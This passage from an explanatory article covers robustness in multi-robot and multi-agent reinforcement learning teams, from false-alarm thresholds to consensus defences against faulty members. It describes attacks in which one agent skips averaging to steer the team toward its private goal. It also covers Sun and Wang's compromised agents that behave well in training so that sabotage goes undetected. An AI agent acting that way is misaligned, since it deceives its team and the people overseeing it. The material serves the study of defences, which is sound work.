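0.1 × 0.95 / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.39) ≈ 0.21

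Lifting is still worth about 6.8 points on average, more than twice the value of the small job, so robot 1 should carry on. If only 1 per cent of healthy missions produced an alarm, the probability that robot 2 had failed after an alarm would be 91 per cent, and robot 1 should switch to the small job. The two choices are equally good when about 12 per cent of healthy missions produce a false alarm. This break-even rate would drop to about 1.1 per cent if robot 2 failed in only one mission out of 100.

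The threshold also depends on how many points the team loses when Robot 1 lifts with a failed partner. If the team lost 100 points instead of 5, perhaps because the load could fall on someone, the threshold would drop to about 6 per cent, and Robot 1 should switch after either alarm.

Stopping safely is the last resort. It requires a safe state that the remaining agents can reach without the suspect. A wheeled robot can stand still, but a drone has to land, and two robots holding a table have to put it down together. A vehicle that brakes suddenly may endanger the one behind it. Stopping also ends the mission, so at the false-alarm rate above, a team that stopped at every alarm would abandon 39 per cent of the missions in which no agent had failed.

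A developer can reduce these harms by making the first response easy to reverse. Robot 1 could pause, raise its end of the table slightly and check whether robot 2 follows. If the alarm is false, the robots lose little time, and the check provides new evidence about whether to continue.

When a healthy drone leaves its usual route to help after a failure, it may look faulty to the others and trigger further alarms, because the detectors learned from a team in which everyone behaved normally. The developer should train the detectors on the fallback plans too. The drones should also record their observations and actions so that engineers can later look for the agent that failed first, using a method such as Shefin and colleagues'.

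### Agents that learn from one another

A false member can do more lasting damage during training, because the others may keep what they learned from it. With a central trainer, one program sees all the data. Some teams have no such trainer. Each agent has its own private reward, for example because it belongs to a different company, and the team's goal is to maximise the average. To estimate that average, the agents repeatedly send their estimates to their neighbours and average what they receive:

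new vᵢ = sum over j of cᵢⱼ × vⱼ

where vⱼ is agent j's latest estimate and the weights cᵢⱼ add up to 1. Between rounds of averaging, each agent also adjusts its estimate to its own reward. Engineers call such an averaging scheme a consensus algorithm.

A single extreme value can distort an average. Suppose four honest agents estimate a value as 9, 10, 10 and 11, and a fifth reports 100. The average of all five is 28, although the honest average is 10. Trimming limits this distortion by having each agent discard the highest and lowest values before averaging. Here, that leaves 10, 10 and 11, with an average of 10.3. Whatever the fifth agent reports, the trimmed average stays between 9.7 and 10.3.

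A false participant can steer the others without sending extreme values if it keeps sending its own estimate and ignores theirs. Suppose four agents start at 10 and a fifth always reports 20. In each round, the four replace their estimates with the average of all five. They are at 12 after one round, 13.6 after two and about 18.9 after ten, and they continue to approach 20.

Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta (2021) proved in *Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning* that the same happens when the agents are learning. If one agent skips the averaging step, the others' estimates of the team's reward and value converge to ones that fit only that agent's private reward. The other agents then adjust their policies to serve its goal instead of the team's. The proof assumes that the estimates are weighted sums of fixed features. It concerns a deliberate attacker, but a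 broken receiver could have a similar effect, because an agent that can send but not receive would also never take in the others' estimates.

In a simulation with neural networks, Figura and colleagues placed five agents on a 6 × 6 grid, each with its own target. After 200 training episodes, all five reached their targets when every agent took part in the averaging. When one agent skipped the averaging, only that agent reached its target.

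### What trimming leaves behind

Trimming extreme values limits the damage from a failed agent but doesn't remove it. In *Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2021), each agent discards the H largest and H smallest values it receives. The honest agents' estimates provably settle near the right answer, but may not reach it exactly.

The network must also be (2H + 1)-robust. A network is r-robust if, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group has a member with r or more neighbours outside the group. Without enough such links, two groups could each discard the other's values as outliers and never agree. Five agents that can all talk to one another form a 3-robust network, so they can tolerate one false member. Robustness is hard to check in large networks because the problem is coNP-complete, and no known method solves every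 case efficiently.

The remaining error arises because false values inside the normal range survive trimming and because trimming can discard honest information. In the example above, the agent that reported 9 was honest and may have been the only one to detect a penalty. Its neighbours now discard its estimate, although it still uses theirs.

*Resilient Multi agent Reinforcement Learning Using Medoid and Soft medoid Based Aggregation* proposes another rule, in which an agent adopts the medoid, the received estimate with the smallest total distance to the others. For the estimates 9, 10, 10, 11 and 100, the medoid is 10. The paper proves convergence to an optimal solution under its assumptions and reports better simulation results than averaging or taking the median.

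### Checking messages by a second route

Lee and Panagou (2026), in *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Multi-Agent Q-Learning*, remove the remaining error, but only for a narrower kind of fault that they call a Byzantine edge attack. In this attack, every agent follows the rules, but messages between agents may change or disappear on at most F links in each round of communication.

In this method, each agent sends its estimate to its neighbours, and then every agent passes on what it has received, so an agent gets several copies of the same estimate by different routes. It accepts a value only if at least 3F + 1 copies agree. With one bad link (F = 1), at most three copies can be false, because two agents may receive a wrong value in the first round and pass it on, and the link may corrupt one more copy in the second. A value that appears in four matching copies must therefore be genuine.

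This needs a dense network. Any two agents must share either no neighbours or at least 6F + 1, where a direct link between the two counts as one shared neighbour. The pairs that share enough neighbours must also connect the whole team. For F = 1, the team needs at least eight agents. Lee and Panagou's construction for ten agents links seven of them to everybody, which uses 42 of the 45 possible links. A computer can check this condition quickly, which it can't do for robustness, but the second round of messages adds a lot of traffic.

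Lee and Panagou prove that, under this condition, every agent's Q-values converge to the optimal ones with probability 1. The theorem covers Q-learning with a separate table entry for each state and action, and it requires training to visit every entry infinitely often.

In one simulation, ten agents had to choose the best pair of robots for each of six tasks, with one corrupted link per round. The proposed method found the right pair every time, while an existing method based on trimming chose the wrong pair for four tasks.

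*Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee and Panagou, 2026) extends the idea to actor-critic learning, in which each agent trains a policy and a critic, and allows a much sparser network. For F = 1, it is enough that any two agents share either at least three neighbours or none, and that the pairs sharing at least three connect the whole team. An agent then accepts a value if two copies agree. The same recipe needs only 24 links for ten agents. Part of the saving comes from assuming a weaker attacker, which can corrupt F messages in total across both rounds instead of F links in each.

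By the theorem, the critics converge to the same limits as they would without corrupted messages, and the policies settle at a locally stable point. As in actor-critic learning without attacks, that point may not be the best possible policy. The proof again requires the estimates to be weighted sums of fixed features.

Lee and Panagou's experiment used neural networks, which the theorem doesn't cover. Ten agents had to form a circle around a landmark, with one or two corrupted links. Over five training runs, their method matched the reward of a team without corrupted messages, while teams that used trimming or a related defence earned less. Lee and Panagou describe this as a multi-robot task, but they ran it in simulation, as Kazari and colleagues and Figura and colleagues did with their experiments.

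Lee and Panagou's method assumes honest agents, so it protects a team from bad radio links but not from a member that skips the averaging step. If a faulty agent sends the same wrong estimate to everyone, all the copies agree and the check accepts them. The other agents cannot see its private reward, so they cannot show that the estimate is wrong. Lee and Panagou note that finding the exact optimum is generally impossible with Byzantine agents.

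### Agents that carry out a different action

Checking messages doesn't help if an agent agrees to a plan and then does something else. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (Sun and Wang, August 2026) studies this problem. In its setting, a central program plans an action for every agent, but a fixed, unknown group of compromised agents may replace their own actions after seeing the plan. The program observes the plan, the reward and the next state, but not which agents are compromised or what they did. It must find the plan with the best worst-case return.

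Sun and Wang prove that observation alone may never reveal which choices a compromised member could sabotage. Suppose a team can carry a load by the left or the right route, and robot 2 is compromised but behaves well throughout training. Robot 2 could have ruined the trip on one of the routes, but both succeed every time, so nothing in the data shows which one. Whatever method the program uses to choose routes over 100 trips, there is a version of the problem in which it takes the dangerous route at least 50 times on average. A perfect record is therefore weak evidence of safety if the compromised member never did its worst.

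They also prove an upper limit on how far a learning program falls short of the best worst-case return. Over K episodes, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the total shortfall is at most

H² × S × √(A × K) + D

where H is the number of steps per episode, S the number of states and A the number of joint actions. D measures how much milder the compromised agents were than they could have been. If they always do their worst, D is zero and the average shortfall per episode shrinks towards zero as training continues. A developer can arrange this in a simulator by training against a worst-case policy.

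The guarantee is far from practical use. With ten steps, ten states and two robots that each have two actions, the limit calculated from the published constants becomes informative only after more than 80 billion episodes. In every episode, the program must also solve a planning problem for which Sun and Wang give no efficient method.
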